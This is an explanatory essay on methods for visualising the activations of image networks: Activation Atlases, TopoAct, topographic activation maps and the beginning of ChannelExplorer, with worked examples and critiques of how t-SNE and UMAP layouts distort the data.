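The layout shows which photographs the network treats as similar, but the viewer has to guess why. If ten photographs of dogs on lawns appear close together, the reason could be the dogs or the lawns.

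### Building an Activation Atlas

An Activation Atlas replaces the photographs with synthetic images of the features the network detects. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, using GoogLeNet. The method passes a million random ImageNet training images through the network and keeps one activation vector from each, taken at a random position in the chosen layer. It avoids the edges, where the image border affects the values. UMAP then places the vectors on a plane.

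A million dots would be unreadable, so the program lays a grid over the plane and averages the vectors in each cell. Feature visualisation turns each average into a small picture, and cells with more vectors can have larger pictures.

The pictures need a slightly unusual target. Feature visualisation normally looks for an image whose activation vector $h$ has a large dot product with the target vector $v$. An image can achieve that while also activating channels that have nothing to do with the target. Carter and colleagues therefore multiply the dot product by a power of the cosine similarity:

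$$(h\cdot v)\left(\frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}\right)^{n}$$

Suppose the target is (1, 0), meaning "dog" without "grass". The dot product is 5 for an image with activations (5, 5) and only 4 for an image with activations (4, 0), so the image with grass ranks higher. With $n=1$, the scores become about 3.5 and 4, which puts the image without grass first.

Each cell also gets a class label. For every sampled vector, the program estimates its effect on the score $y^c$ of each class $c$ by multiplying each activation by the gradient of the score:

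$$s_c=\sum_k h_k\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial h_k}$$

If two channels have activations of 4 and 1, and the class score rises by 0.5 per unit of the first and falls by 1 per unit of the second, the estimate is 4 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 1. Averaging each class's estimates over a cell shows which class its vectors support most. Grad-CAM uses the same gradients but averages them over all positions first. The estimate is straightforward in the last layer before the class scores because the relationship there is linear. Further back, the estimate is only an approximation, and in early layers the effects are so small that the labels are fairly arbitrary.

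In mixed4c, a layer near the middle of the network, one corner of the atlas contains animal heads. The areas below them show fur, legs on various kinds of ground, bare ground, and then beaches and water. The opposite side has text and people. ImageNet has very few classes for people, so the labels there are for things that people use or wear, such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie".

Atlases of other layers suggest how these groups develop. In mixed4c, sand and water occupy different areas, and both support the class "sandbar". In mixed5b, the last layer before the class scores, a single picture seems to combine sand and water.

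### Why random positions help, and what they lose

Sampling one position per image avoids the problem of objects appearing in different places. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so an activation vector from the top left of one image can be compared directly with one from the bottom right of another.

In the earlier 2 × 2 example, images A and B have dogs in opposite corners. If we add a second channel that responds to grass, with an activation of 3 wherever there is no dog, each image has one vector (4, 0) and three vectors (0, 3). The two dog vectors are identical, so UMAP would place them together. A randomly chosen position contains the dog only a quarter of the time, but that is enough with a million images.

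The drawback is that the atlas no longer records where a vector came from. In mixed4c, each image has 14 × 14 positions, so the sample leaves out 195 of the image's 196 vectors. Things that fill much of a photograph, such as grass or sea, contribute more vectors than small objects do. The number of vectors in a cell therefore depends on how much area something covers as well as how many images contain it.

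The atlas also can't show which features occur together. In mixed4d, vectors that support "fireboat" fall into separate areas resembling windows, cranes and water. The window vectors support "streetcar" even more strongly. Carter and colleagues reasonably infer that the network identifies a fireboat by the combination, but the atlas doesn't show whether the windows and the water came from the same photographs. The hands and fish in the tench photographs could likewise end up far apart, with nothing to connect them. Each vector does retain some context, because its receptive field covers more than its own position.

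### The baseball and the great white shark

The best evidence for the atlas comes from using it to predict the network's mistakes. Carter and colleagues made smaller atlases from only the vectors that support a chosen class. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* gives the example of "red fox", whose atlas shows pointed ears, white snouts and wooded or snowy backgrounds. To compare two classes, they set each vector's horizontal position by the difference between its estimated effects on the two class scores, and used t-SNE to arrange similar vectors near each other vertically.

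When Carter and colleagues compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", the shark side included a picture resembling a baseball. The activation vectors behind that picture supported "baseball" more than any other class. The researchers think the network uses the same detector for a ball's red stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top answer became "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the answer became "baseball".

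Comparing "snorkel" with "scuba diver" showed something similar. The scuba diver side had a round, shiny, metallic shape that strongly supported "steam locomotive", presumably because air tanks look like parts of a locomotive. Noodles were a weaker clue for separating "wok" from "frying pan", and pasting them in lowered the "frying pan" score less. This fits the atlas, where the noodles lay closer to the middle.

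These examples were hand-picked, so the researchers then tested sets of ten patches on 1,000 training images of the class in question. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images. Choosing the best of the four corners and the most effective size raised this to about 1 in 2, partly because it gave each patch several attempts.

Activation Atlas also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that the patches weren't only covering up evidence for the original class. A stricter control would be another real object of the same size, such as an orange. If the orange changed as many classifications from whale to shark, the baseball's stitching would explain little of the effect. Pasting in a baseball without stitching would test that explanation more directly.

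A person designed these patches after looking at the atlas, and many of them fooled the network. That is much better support for a visualisation than pictures that merely look meaningful. It doesn't depend on the accuracy of the two-dimensional layout, because Carter and colleagues tested the patches on the network itself. However, they tested only one network, and not every pair of classes yields a patch. They also point out that patches optimised by computer fool networks much more reliably than these do.

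### The limits of an atlas

An atlas covers only the kinds of images sampled to make it, so one made without photographs of X-rays won't show how the network responds to them. Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 vectors were often enough, provided they came from the kind of images under study.

The size of the grid cells affects the map much as bar width affects a histogram. Large cells can average away an important feature. They can also combine different vectors, such as (4, 0) and (0, 4), into an average of (2, 2), which neither image produced. In some examples, the cells become smaller as the user zooms in. The settings of UMAP or t-SNE also change the layout, sometimes considerably.

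Atlases of two layers don't share a layout, so fruit may be at the left in one and at the bottom in the next. Atlases of two slightly different networks have the same problem, so atlases can't be used to see what changed after retraining.

Carter and colleagues tried clustering the full vectors instead of dividing up the plane. They used k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, and two other algorithms. They rejected the results because they judged the pictures worse and harder to interpret, and because a grid makes zooming easier. Those are good reasons for choosing a display, but they don't show that the grid represents the vectors more faithfully.

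### What two-dimensional layouts distort

Each cell of an atlas averages vectors that are close together on the plane, which makes sense only if they were also close together in the original high-dimensional space. Readers may also assume, for example, that two groups with a gap between them are very different. Tests of t-SNE and UMAP suggest that both assumptions are risky.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show why a gap can mislead. t-SNE converts the distance $d_{ij}$ between vectors $i$ and $j$ into a share of $i$'s attention:

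$$P_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The perplexity setting determines the width $\sigma_i$. The layout depends on the distances only through these shares. Adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor, $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$. This factor cancels, so the shares and therefore the plot stay the same.

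Suppose vectors in the same group are 1 apart and vectors in different groups are 3 apart. Adding 100 to each squared distance changes the distances to about 10.05 and 10.44. The groups are now barely separated, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same plot, including the wide gap between them. The silhouette score, which measures separation by dividing the difference between the two distances by the larger one, falls from 0.67 to 0.04.

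Bergam and colleagues also prove that two datasets with almost identical distances between points can produce entirely different t-SNE plots. In one demonstration, they started with 200 points that were all equally far apart and changed the squared distances by no more than about 1%. t-SNE drew very different shapes depending on the changes. Vectors with hundreds of dimensions often resemble these points because the distances between them tend to be similar.

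Dimensionality reduction can also hide unusual vectors. On financial data with 5,050 users, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent users with the rest, while PCA kept most of them separate. An atlas could similarly place a few vectors from very unusual photographs in an ordinary-looking area.

The main atlases use UMAP, which Bergam and colleagues studied through experiments, without proofs. Like t-SNE, UMAP drew much the same clusters for a real dataset and for a version with hardly any separation, and it was just as unstable when points were nearly equidistant. It was less sensitive than t-SNE to a single point added to disrupt the layout. According to *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), UMAP pulls neighbours together more strongly than t-SNE, so its clusters look tighter. Both methods can also produce different layouts from different starting positions.

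Whether close neighbours stay together matters more for an atlas, because it determines which activation vectors each grid cell averages. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, measured this on gene activity in single biological cells. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest on the two-dimensional map, using the Jaccard distance (1 minus the intersection over union). The average distance was consistently above 0.7 for both t-SNE and UMAP. At 0.7, the two lists share about 14 members, so more than half of the neighbours have changed.

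Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that Chari and Pachter used inadequate measures. They accept that the layouts don't preserve distances, but argue that measures of neighbourhoods and classes show useful biological information. The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because a layout can replace half of a biological cell's nearest neighbours with others of the same type. It would then score poorly on neighbour preservation but still group the types correctly. Similarly, replacing one dog-ear activation with another in an activation atlas would hardly change the average for that grid cell.

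Later measurements partly support both views. Han (2026), in *Quantifying local and global fidelity of nonlinear embeddings*, compared layouts of twelve large datasets. t-SNE preserved each point's ten nearest neighbours better than PCA on all twelve, but PCA was significantly better on seven for neighbourhoods of 30% to 50% of the data. On MNIST, t-SNE was more faithful for neighbourhoods of up to a fifth of the data, and PCA for larger ones. On the four datasets Han studied in detail, even the best layout kept only 12% to 46% of the ten nearest neighbours, after a correction for chance.

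Some loss seems unavoidable. Bergam and colleagues cite *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) as theoretical evidence that any method that maps data to a small, fixed number of dimensions misrepresents neighbourhoods for almost all inputs.

The evidence closest to an atlas comes from Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*. They passed CIFAR-10 photographs through the network ResNet-18 and arranged the resulting vectors with t-SNE. Some images were ambiguous, with the network's probabilities spread over several classes, but t-SNE placed them inside well-separated clusters, which made them look like clear cases. A low perplexity setting also tended to create small clusters that were not in the data.

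Liu and colleagues find the misplaced images by changing one input moderately, keeping the rest of the layout fixed and measuring how far that input's point moves. If it moves far, it could almost as easily have been placed elsewhere. The method needs no class labels and could mark doubtful areas of an atlas.

Paths through a layout need similar caution. Carter and colleagues trace one path along which the number of people seems to grow, and another that goes from water to beach to rocky cliffs. They warn that they drew these paths on the 2D layout after it was made and don't know what they correspond to among the full vectors. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists false trajectories among the known faults of UMAP and t-SNE.

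On this evidence, an atlas is more reliable as a list of what a layer detects than as a map of how those things are related. A picture in one cell is worth following up, as the baseball was, but the placement of fruit next to people probably means little. Printing the spread of the full vectors in each cell beside its picture would help, much as Karpathy's seams show true distances between images.

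### TopoAct and the mapper algorithm

Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) object that an atlas averages vectors according to their positions on the plane. To address the distortion, their method, *TopoAct*, finds clusters among the full vectors before drawing anything. It then draws a graph with one node per cluster and links two nodes if their clusters share members. The nodes are positioned for legibility, so only the links show which clusters are related.

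TopoAct builds the graph with the mapper algorithm, which other researchers had developed for data in general. The algorithm first gives each vector a number, called the lens. TopoAct uses the vector's norm, which is large when the layer responds strongly. The algorithm then divides the range of the lens into overlapping intervals and clusters the vectors within each interval. Because the intervals overlap, some vectors belong to clusters in two intervals, and the graph links clusters that share vectors.

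Suppose a layer has one channel for legs and one for faces, and produces seven activation vectors: a = (1, 1), b = (2, 1), c = (1, 2), d = (4, 1), e = (1, 4), f = (6, 1) and g = (1, 6). Their norms are about 1.4 for a, 2.2 for b and c, 4.1 for d and e, and 6.1 for f and g. Two vectors belong to the same cluster if they are at most 2 apart, or if a chain of vectors connects them, each at most 2 from the next.

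| Interval of norms | Vectors in it | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | a, b, c | {a, b, c} |
| 2 to 5 | b, c, d, e | {b, c, d, e} |
| 4 to 7 | d, e, f, g | {d, f} and {e, g} |

The first two clusters share b and c, so they are linked. The second is also linked to {d, f} because they share d, and to {e, g} because they share e. The graph is therefore a line that forks into a branch for legs and a branch for faces. If the intervals did not overlap, the clusters would share no members and the graph would have no links.

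The algorithm can also find loops. Rathore and colleagues illustrate this with points scattered around a circle, using the distance from the lowest point as the lens. The lowest and highest intervals each contain one cluster, while the middle interval contains two, one on the left side of the circle and one on the right. Linking the four clusters gives a ring.

### Branches and loops in GoogLeNet

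For the real network, Rathore and colleagues took 300 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and kept one random position per image, as in an atlas. They divided the norms into 70 intervals. They clustered the vectors with DBSCAN, which builds clusters from vectors that have enough neighbours within a set distance and leaves out isolated ones. Each node can show a feature visualisation of its average vector, as in an atlas. The user can also view example photographs from the three most common classes in a cluster.

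One fork in mixed4c resembles the invented example. The node where it divides contains 381 vectors, and its most common classes are "rugby ball", "Indian elephant" and "wig". The photographs contain legs, faces or both, although the classes seem unrelated. The synthetic images along one branch look like animal legs, and the classes are mostly dogs and horses. The synthetic images along the other branch look like distorted human faces, and the photographs contain people, although the class names don't mention them.

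A later layer, mixed5a, has a fork between birds' faces and mammals' faces. Another fork in mixed4c separates the dark round shape of a wheel from the pattern of its tread. The loops seem to connect parts of the same kind of animal. One loop in mixed4d runs through six clusters of mostly dogs and foxes, from fur to noses, ears and eyes. One of the six is too blurred to identify.

Rathore and colleagues also applied TopoAct to ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10. In the last layer they examined, images of horses and deer share one node, then split into separate branches. No earlier layer showed such a clear fork, so they suggest that TopoAct could show where a network starts to separate two classes.

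As a check, Rathore and colleagues highlighted the vectors from the leg and face branches in t-SNE and UMAP layouts of all 300,000 vectors. The highlighted points were scattered over both layouts, which they take as a sign that TopoAct finds structure the layouts miss. The scatter could also mean that the vectors in the fork aren't very similar to each other, because a chain of small steps can connect distant points.

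Rathore and colleagues then applied PCA to the vectors in the fork alone, and the two branches lay along different directions. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the clustering had already put the legs and faces into separate groups, so one would expect them to look separate. A further test with about 86,000 neighbouring vectors gives better evidence, because the vectors in the fork formed clusters distinct from their surroundings. They conclude that the fork is not spurious. The test does support a real difference between the groups, but a fork would also require a common stem from which both branches gradually diverge.

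### Do the shapes survive other settings?

In the seven-vector example, the same vectors produce a fork or not depending on the clustering distance. The fork appears at any distance from 2 to about 4.2. At 4.5, d and e join the same cluster in the last interval, so the two branches merge and the graph becomes a straight line. At 1.5, the graph splits into disconnected pieces.

Rathore and colleagues had to choose such a distance for real data, where no value is obviously right. They used both a fixed distance of 1,000 for every layer and a distance adapted to each layer, which ranged from 260 to 1,750. Combining these with three amounts of overlap between intervals (20%, 30% and 50%) gave six graphs per layer. The leg and face fork comes from a graph with the adapted distance, 1,330, and the bird and mammal fork comes from one with the fixed distance. For ResNet-18, the horse and deer fork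 comes from a graph with 40 intervals and 20% overlap, and a fork between frogs and cats in the same layer comes from one with 100 intervals and 40% overlap.

Each example therefore comes from one choice of settings, and the examples alone can't establish whether the shape would appear with another. Rathore and colleagues say further analysis is needed to determine how stable the results are under other choices of images and activation vectors. They also warn of confirmation bias, because users may adjust the settings until they see what they hoped to see. Mathematical results on choosing the settings exist, but they rest on assumptions about the data that the researchers could not verify for activation vectors.

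Another difficulty is that the lens produces clusters of very uneven size. Most norms in a layer lie near the middle of the range, so intervals of equal width contain very different numbers of vectors. Some clusters had a handful of members and others had thousands, too many for three class names to describe. The branches and loops in the examples consist of relatively small clusters. For instance, the wheel fork divides at a node with only 136 of the 300,000 vectors. Rathore and colleagues suggest using intervals that each contain about the same number of vectors, but leave this for future work.

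One could test this directly by drawing new random positions from the same images, rebuilding the graph many times and counting how often legs and faces still fork from a common node. Repeating this across the six settings would show whether the fork is a property of the network or of one particular graph. Until someone does this for a given shape, it is safer to treat the clusters as groups worth inspecting and the branches between them as guesses.

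## Topographic activation maps: arranging neurons by similar responses

Activation Atlas and TopoAct arrange activation vectors, whereas topographic activation maps arrange the neurons themselves. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (Krug, Ratul and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method, which gives every neuron in a layer a fixed place on a plane, near other neurons that respond to the same groups of images. The method then colours the layout once for each group to show the neurons' average responses, so a viewer can compare a network's responses to dogs and cats by looking at two coloured discs.

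The idea for topographic activation maps comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers often draw these recordings on a top view of the head, with colours showing the activity at each place. Unlike electrodes, the channels of a layer have no physical positions and come in an arbitrary order, so a program has to compute where to place them.

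An alternative is to train the network so that neighbouring neurons become similar. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps* (2019) tried this by encouraging neighbouring filters to have similar weights. Features still ended up spread over too many regions, and inputs optimised to activate one region showed no interpretable pattern. Krug and colleagues instead arrange the neurons after training, so their method also works on networks already in use.

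### From group averages to a coloured disc

The user first chooses the groups, which can be classes, misclassified images or any other subsets. The program averages each neuron's activation over each group, as ActiVis does, and then subtracts the neuron's average over all the groups. If $m_{gk}$ is the average of neuron $k$ for group $g$, and there are $G$ groups, the result is

$$z_{gk}=m_{gk}-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{h=1}^{G}m_{hk}$$

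Krug and colleagues call the full set of these values for a layer a neuron activation profile. Here is an invented example with four neurons and three groups:

| Neuron | Mean for dogs, cats, cars | Average of the three | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 2, 2 | 4 | +4, −2, −2 |
| 2 | 7, 1, 1 | 3 | +4, −2, −2 |
| 3 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Neurons 1 and 2 now have the same values, so the layout should put them together. Neuron 3 responds to everything and neuron 4 to nothing, but the values for both become zero because neither neuron distinguishes the groups. A table of plain averages would show the difference between neurons 3 and 4.

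The values also depend on which groups the user includes. Suppose we add a group of wolf images, and neuron 1 averages 8 on them. The neuron's overall average rises to 5, so its value for dogs falls from +4 to +3, even though its response to dogs hasn't changed.

The next step is the layout. The program treats each neuron's values as a vector and uses a method such as UMAP to place neurons with similar vectors close together. UMAP leaves dense clumps and gaps, so a second step spreads the neurons evenly. It treats them as particles that push each other apart when they are close and pull weakly when they are far apart. For neuron $i$, at distance $d_{ij}$ from neuron $j$ on the plane, the force is

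$$f(i)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\frac{1.5}{(d_{ij}+1)^3}-15\,e^{-d_{ij}/2}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons. The first term attracts and the second repels. With these constants, two neurons repel each other until they are about 24 units apart. After 1,000 steps of this procedure, a form of particle swarm optimisation, the neurons fill a roughly round area.

Finally, the program colours each neuron red if its value for the group is above zero, blue if it is below and white if it is zero. It fills in the colours between neurons by linear interpolation to make an image of 100 × 100 pixels. Within a layer, all groups share one colour scale, so the same shade of red means the same value in every disc. Colours can't be compared this way between layers or networks.

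The even spacing matters because interpolation also colours the gaps between neurons. In a layout made with t-SNE alone, a few strongly active neurons lay in the middle of an empty area. Their red spread across it, making most of the layer look highly active.

Krug (2024), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Analysis and Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*, warns that spacing the neurons evenly removes information about how similar any two neurons are, so the maps support conclusions only about groups. The distortions of two-dimensional layouts affect such conclusions less than they affect an atlas, because each neuron keeps its own value wherever it lies, and two groups with identical values get identical discs under any layout. However, a poor layout scatters the colours and makes real differences harder to see.

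### Choosing among eleven layouts

Krug and colleagues compared eleven ways of computing the layout. Five place neurons by similarity alone: PCA, t-SNE, UMAP, a self-organising map (a grid trained so that neighbouring cells become similar) and a graph that links the 7.5% most similar pairs of neurons. Another five each use one of these methods and then apply the spacing step. The last starts with neurons in random positions and balances similarity against spacing as it runs.

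The researchers used two small networks trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and treated each of the ten digits as a group. One network had a single fully connected hidden layer of 128 neurons, and the other had two convolutional layers of 128 channels each. They first looked at the fully connected network's maps for the digit 0 and kept only the six methods with a spacing step, whose maps were round and had no gaps. They then ran each of these methods 100 times on the same input and added a baseline that placed the neurons at random and then spaced them evenly, ignoring similarity.

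To measure the quality of a map, they blurred it, or shrank it and enlarged it again, and calculated how much the pixels changed. A map with large, smooth regions changes little. They also counted the separate red and blue regions and measured their average size, treating a few large regions as better than many small ones.

For the fully connected network, UMAP and t-SNE with spacing gave the best results. t-SNE did slightly but not significantly better on the blurring and shrinking tests, while UMAP produced clearly better regions. For the convolutional network, UMAP with spacing ranked first on every measure, so Krug and colleagues chose it for the rest of their work.

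In the thesis, Krug compared the layout methods again, using a measure that gives higher scores to large regions without dents. UMAP with spacing still scored highest for the fully connected network. For a convolutional network, PCA with spacing scored higher on average, although UMAP produced the best individual maps. UMAP took 43 minutes to compute 100 layouts, while t-SNE took almost five hours. Krug kept UMAP because it did well on both kinds of network. This seems a sensible compromise, but UMAP's advantage is smaller than the 2022 results suggest.

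A larger problem is that all these measures are based on how a map looks. Krug tested this with digits placed at random positions in an empty image twice as wide and twice as high. The resulting maps scored slightly higher than maps of centred digits, although one would expect them to be less informative because averaging such images blurs the digits together. As Krug points out, a map can look good without containing useful information about the network.

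### Planted label errors

The first application was finding wrong labels. Krug and colleagues trained the network on the correct labels of Fashion MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, shoes and bags. They then relabelled 90% of the "T-shirt/top" test images as "trouser". They split the images under each label into correctly and wrongly classified ones, which made 20 groups, and computed the averages from 200 random images per group.

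The two discs looked very different for several labels, but "trouser" was the only label for which the disc of the wrongly classified images resembled that of another class, the correctly classified T-shirts. This resemblance is expected, because most of those wrongly classified images showed T-shirts.

In another experiment, they relabelled 90% of the zeros in MNIST's training data as ones, trained a network on these labels, and tested it on correctly labelled digits. This time, the discs for correctly and wrongly classified zeros looked much alike. The network's activations for both groups were typical of zeros, but it had learned to label most zeros as ones.

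The second pattern can also have causes other than wrong labels. In Fashion MNIST, "sneaker" and "ankle boot" had similar discs for correct and wrong classifications even though their labels were unchanged. Krug and colleagues attribute this to the network's difficulty in telling the two apart. Someone who found the pattern in real data would therefore still have to look at the images to check whether the labels were wrong.

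The experiments were also easy tests. Krug calls the 90% error rate unrealistically high and says it makes the maps easier to understand. With so many labels changed, a simple table of predicted labels against given ones would probably reveal the problem, since the network would classify most of the "trouser" errors as T-shirts. The researchers also knew which classes to check. A harder test would be to relabel perhaps 5% of one class and have people look for that class without knowing which one it is.

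All the Fashion MNIST discs had a white region at the upper left. Krug and colleagues take this as a sign that the network doesn't use its full capacity, perhaps because some neurons never activate. But white only means that a neuron's average is the same for every group, as it is for both neurons 3 and 4 in the example. Plain averages would show whether the neurons are inactive, as they did for the expert who used CNNVis.

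### Face photographs in VGG-16

In the second application, Krug and colleagues used an existing network, VGG-16. They passed it photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race, age and binary gender. They made discs of the second pooling layer for FairFace's seven race categories and compared them with discs for seven random groups of photographs.

The race categories were clearly easier to tell apart than the random groups. Only "Latino-Hispanic" could have been mistaken for a random group. "Indian" and "Black" looked similar, as did "East Asian", "Southeast Asian" and "White".

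*Visualizing Bias in Activations of Deep Neural Networks as Topographic Maps*, a 2023 follow-up by Krug, Olson and Stober, added age, gender and the later fifth pooling layer. The thesis reports the same analysis and gives the sample size as 500 photographs per group. In the fifth pooling layer, the maps for "Black" and "Indian" were again highly similar, while those for "White" and "Middle Eastern" had no clear pattern. In the second pooling layer, each race category now had its own pattern, and "White" no longer resembled the two Asian categories. Judgements about which groups look alike may therefore depend on the sample, the layout or the viewer.

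The discs for men and women were almost exact opposites because the values show each group's difference from the average of the two. If a neuron averages 8 for one group and 2 for the other, the average of the two is 5 and the values become +3 and −3. Any two groups would produce mirror images, even random ones. More usefully, the colours in the later layer were stronger for men and women than for random groups. Neighbouring age groups had similar discs, and the youngest and oldest groups differed most from the average.

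Krug and colleagues describe the race result as a racial bias in the network's activations. The result shows that average activations differ more between the categories than between random groups. A classifier built on these activations could therefore learn to treat the categories differently, but according to the 2022 paper, it would not necessarily do so. The discs show only averages, so they don't show how much the activations for individual photographs from different categories overlap.

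The discs also don't show what causes the differences. They could come from skin colour or facial features, but also from lighting or background if these vary between the categories. Balancing the number of people in each category doesn't rule this out. The comparison with random groups is a useful control for chance, although the researchers judged it mostly by eye. Shuffling the category labels many times and measuring the distances between group averages each time would give a proper significance test. Finding out whether the differences lead to unfair results would require training a classifier on VGG-16's activations for a particular task and comparing its errors across the categories.

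### One epoch of training

In the third application, Krug and colleagues followed a small fully connected network as it learned MNIST. They trained it for one epoch, or one pass through the training images, and saved it after each of the 1,875 batches. They computed the layout from the final network and used it for all the earlier versions, which works because a neuron keeps its identity during training.

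Shapes began to appear after about 20 batches and became more distinct after about 120. After about 500, the discs changed little. Those for the digits 1 and 4 were nearly stable by then, while those for 0 and 6 still lost some active regions. Krug and colleagues suggest that digits whose discs settle early are easier to learn.

That conclusion would need a comparison with the network's accuracy for each digit. Because the method subtracts the average over all groups, the disc for 6 can change when the network's responses to other digits change. The layout also favours the end of training. Neurons that respond alike at batch 20 but not at batch 1,875 may lie far apart, so an early disc can look disordered even if the network already has groups of similar neurons. Krug acknowledges this, but a new layout for each step would make the discs impossible to compare. Drawing the series again with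 a layout from an early batch would show whether the shapes then become disordered as training goes on.

### Objects in different places

A weakness of the method in convolutional layers is that it assumes a position shows much the same thing in every image, which is roughly true of centred digits but not of most photographs. The assumption arises because the program computes the layout by averaging a channel's activation maps over each group of images, position by position, and keeping every position as a separate number. With 13 × 13 maps and ten groups, each channel has 1,690 numbers.

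In the earlier 2 × 2 example, a clear dog produced an activation of 4 in one cell. If the dogs in a group appear equally often in each corner, the average map is 1 everywhere, the same as the blanket's map. Two channels that respond to different parts of a dog would also have similar flat averages, so the layout could no longer separate them by where they respond.

The colours don't have this problem, because the program colours each channel by the mean of its averaged map, and that mean is 1 wherever the dogs are. But Krug notes that one number may represent a large map poorly.

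This difference may partly explain why the randomly placed digits produced such tidy maps. When the averages are flat, the layout depends on almost the same information as the colours, so channels with similar colours end up together. With centred digits, the layout also separates channels by position, which the colours don't show. For photographs, it might therefore be better to compute the layout from the channel means too.

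Krug's remedy is to align the images first. For each image, the program finds the position where a small change would most affect the score of the predicted class, and moves that position to the centre. On the randomly placed digits, this made many of the average images recognisable again. But the 9 remained unrecognisable, and the average 7 showed parts of two overlapping sevens because the network used two different places to recognise that digit. Krug recommends using data that are already aligned wherever possible. An ordinary photograph may contain several objects of different sizes, and moving one point to the centre can't align them all.

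Krug also tried colouring each channel by its maximum instead of its mean, which turned large parts of the discs red. This happened because the program subtracts the overall average at each position before it takes the maximum, and almost every channel is above average somewhere. A map of +1, −1, −1 and −1 would be red, although its mean is −0.5. Taking each image's maximum first, as Summit does, and then averaging and subtracting would avoid the problem.

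### Confidence, links between layers and readers

Krug's thesis extends the method in two other directions. One experiment grouped MNIST images by predicted digit and by the network's confidence, meaning the probability it gave its answer. The colours generally became stronger as confidence rose, except in some groups with very few images, where chance differences don't average out. This is a reason for caution with any small group, such as the misclassified images of an easy class. Otto-von-Guericke University Magdeburg's *Explainable AI* page lists the confidence study as a 2025 publication.

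The other extension rotates the layout of one layer until its discs match those of another layer as closely as possible. This makes the layers easier to compare, but a red region in the same place in both doesn't show that one layer's neurons drive the other's. A strongly active neuron has little influence on the next layer if its weights to that layer are small.

The 2022 paper describes the maps as readable without expert knowledge of machine learning. Krug later collected informal feedback at conferences, trade fairs and public events. People generally liked the maps, but first-time viewers needed an expert to explain how to interpret them in detail. Neuroscientists tended to associate regions of the discs with real brain areas, although the two have no functional connection.

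The thesis includes no structured user study, and the group that developed the method ran all the experiments. An outside team could hide label errors of different sizes in a collection of photographs and give some participants the discs and others a table of plain averages. Comparing how many errors each group found and how many false alarms they raised would show whether arranging the neurons helps.

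## ChannelExplorer: channel summaries, overlap and heat maps

A topographic activation map shows group averages, so a single mislabelled photograph is hidden in the average for its class. ChannelExplorer keeps the images separate. It draws a network as a diagram with one box per layer. Opening a box shows how similar the selected images are at that layer and which channels respond to each image. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues list the paper as due to appear in *IEEE Transactions on Visualization and Computer Graphics* in 2026. A preprint came out in May 2025, and the two versions differ in a few places that affect how to judge the results.

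The user starts by choosing classes or defining their own groups, such as natural and urban scenes. Most of the examples use InceptionV3, a successor to GoogLeNet, especially its last convolutional block, mixed10, which has 2,048 channels.

### Four summaries without a sign

ChannelExplorer first reduces each activation map to a single number. It offers four functions for this, and users can add their own:

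$$\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(A^k_{ij})^2},\qquad \sum_{\lvert A^k_{ij}\rvert>T}\lvert A^k_{ij}\rvert,\qquad \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\lvert A^k_{ij}\rvert,\qquad \max_{i,j}\lvert A^k_{ij}\rvert$$

These are the norm, the sum of the values above a threshold $T$, the mean and the maximum. Otsu's algorithm sets the threshold by splitting the values into a low group and a high group, each with as little variation as possible. All four functions use absolute values (the norm does so by squaring). Here are the results for four small maps, with a threshold of 2:

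| Map | Norm | Sum above 2 | Mean | Maximum | Mean with signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, −4, 0, 0 | 5.7 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| −4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | −1 |

The absolute values are needed because the 4 and −4 in the third map would otherwise cancel out. By default, the program reads each channel before ReLU, when the channel can still contain negative numbers.

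The fourth map has the same four summaries as the first, although ReLU would turn it into zeros before it reached the next layer. A channel with an activation of 4 for dogs and −4 for cats would separate the two perfectly, but ChannelExplorer would show it as equally active for both.

Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues explain that they want to measure how selectively a channel responds, not its effect on later layers. Separate summaries for positive and negative values would double the amount of data to compare. They also computed the summaries before and after ReLU and saw no qualitative differences in any view. About 19% of InceptionV3's channels contained negative values, so for most channels the choice makes no difference. These results are reassuring about the overall patterns, but a few channels could still change a lot without visibly altering a whole plot.

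For VGG-16, the summaries before and after ReLU were identical, which is odd because a filter's raw outputs usually include many negative numbers. The program may never have read the raw outputs. The sample script from Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues loads VGG-16 from the software library Keras, whose version applies ReLU inside each convolutional layer.

### A scatterplot with clusters from the full data

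After this step, each image has a list of numbers, one per channel. The first view plots each image as a point on a plane, coloured by class. The 2026 version uses t-SNE by default, and the preprint used UMAP. Users can also choose PCA or multidimensional scaling (MDS), which places the points so that the distances between them approximate the distances between the original lists.

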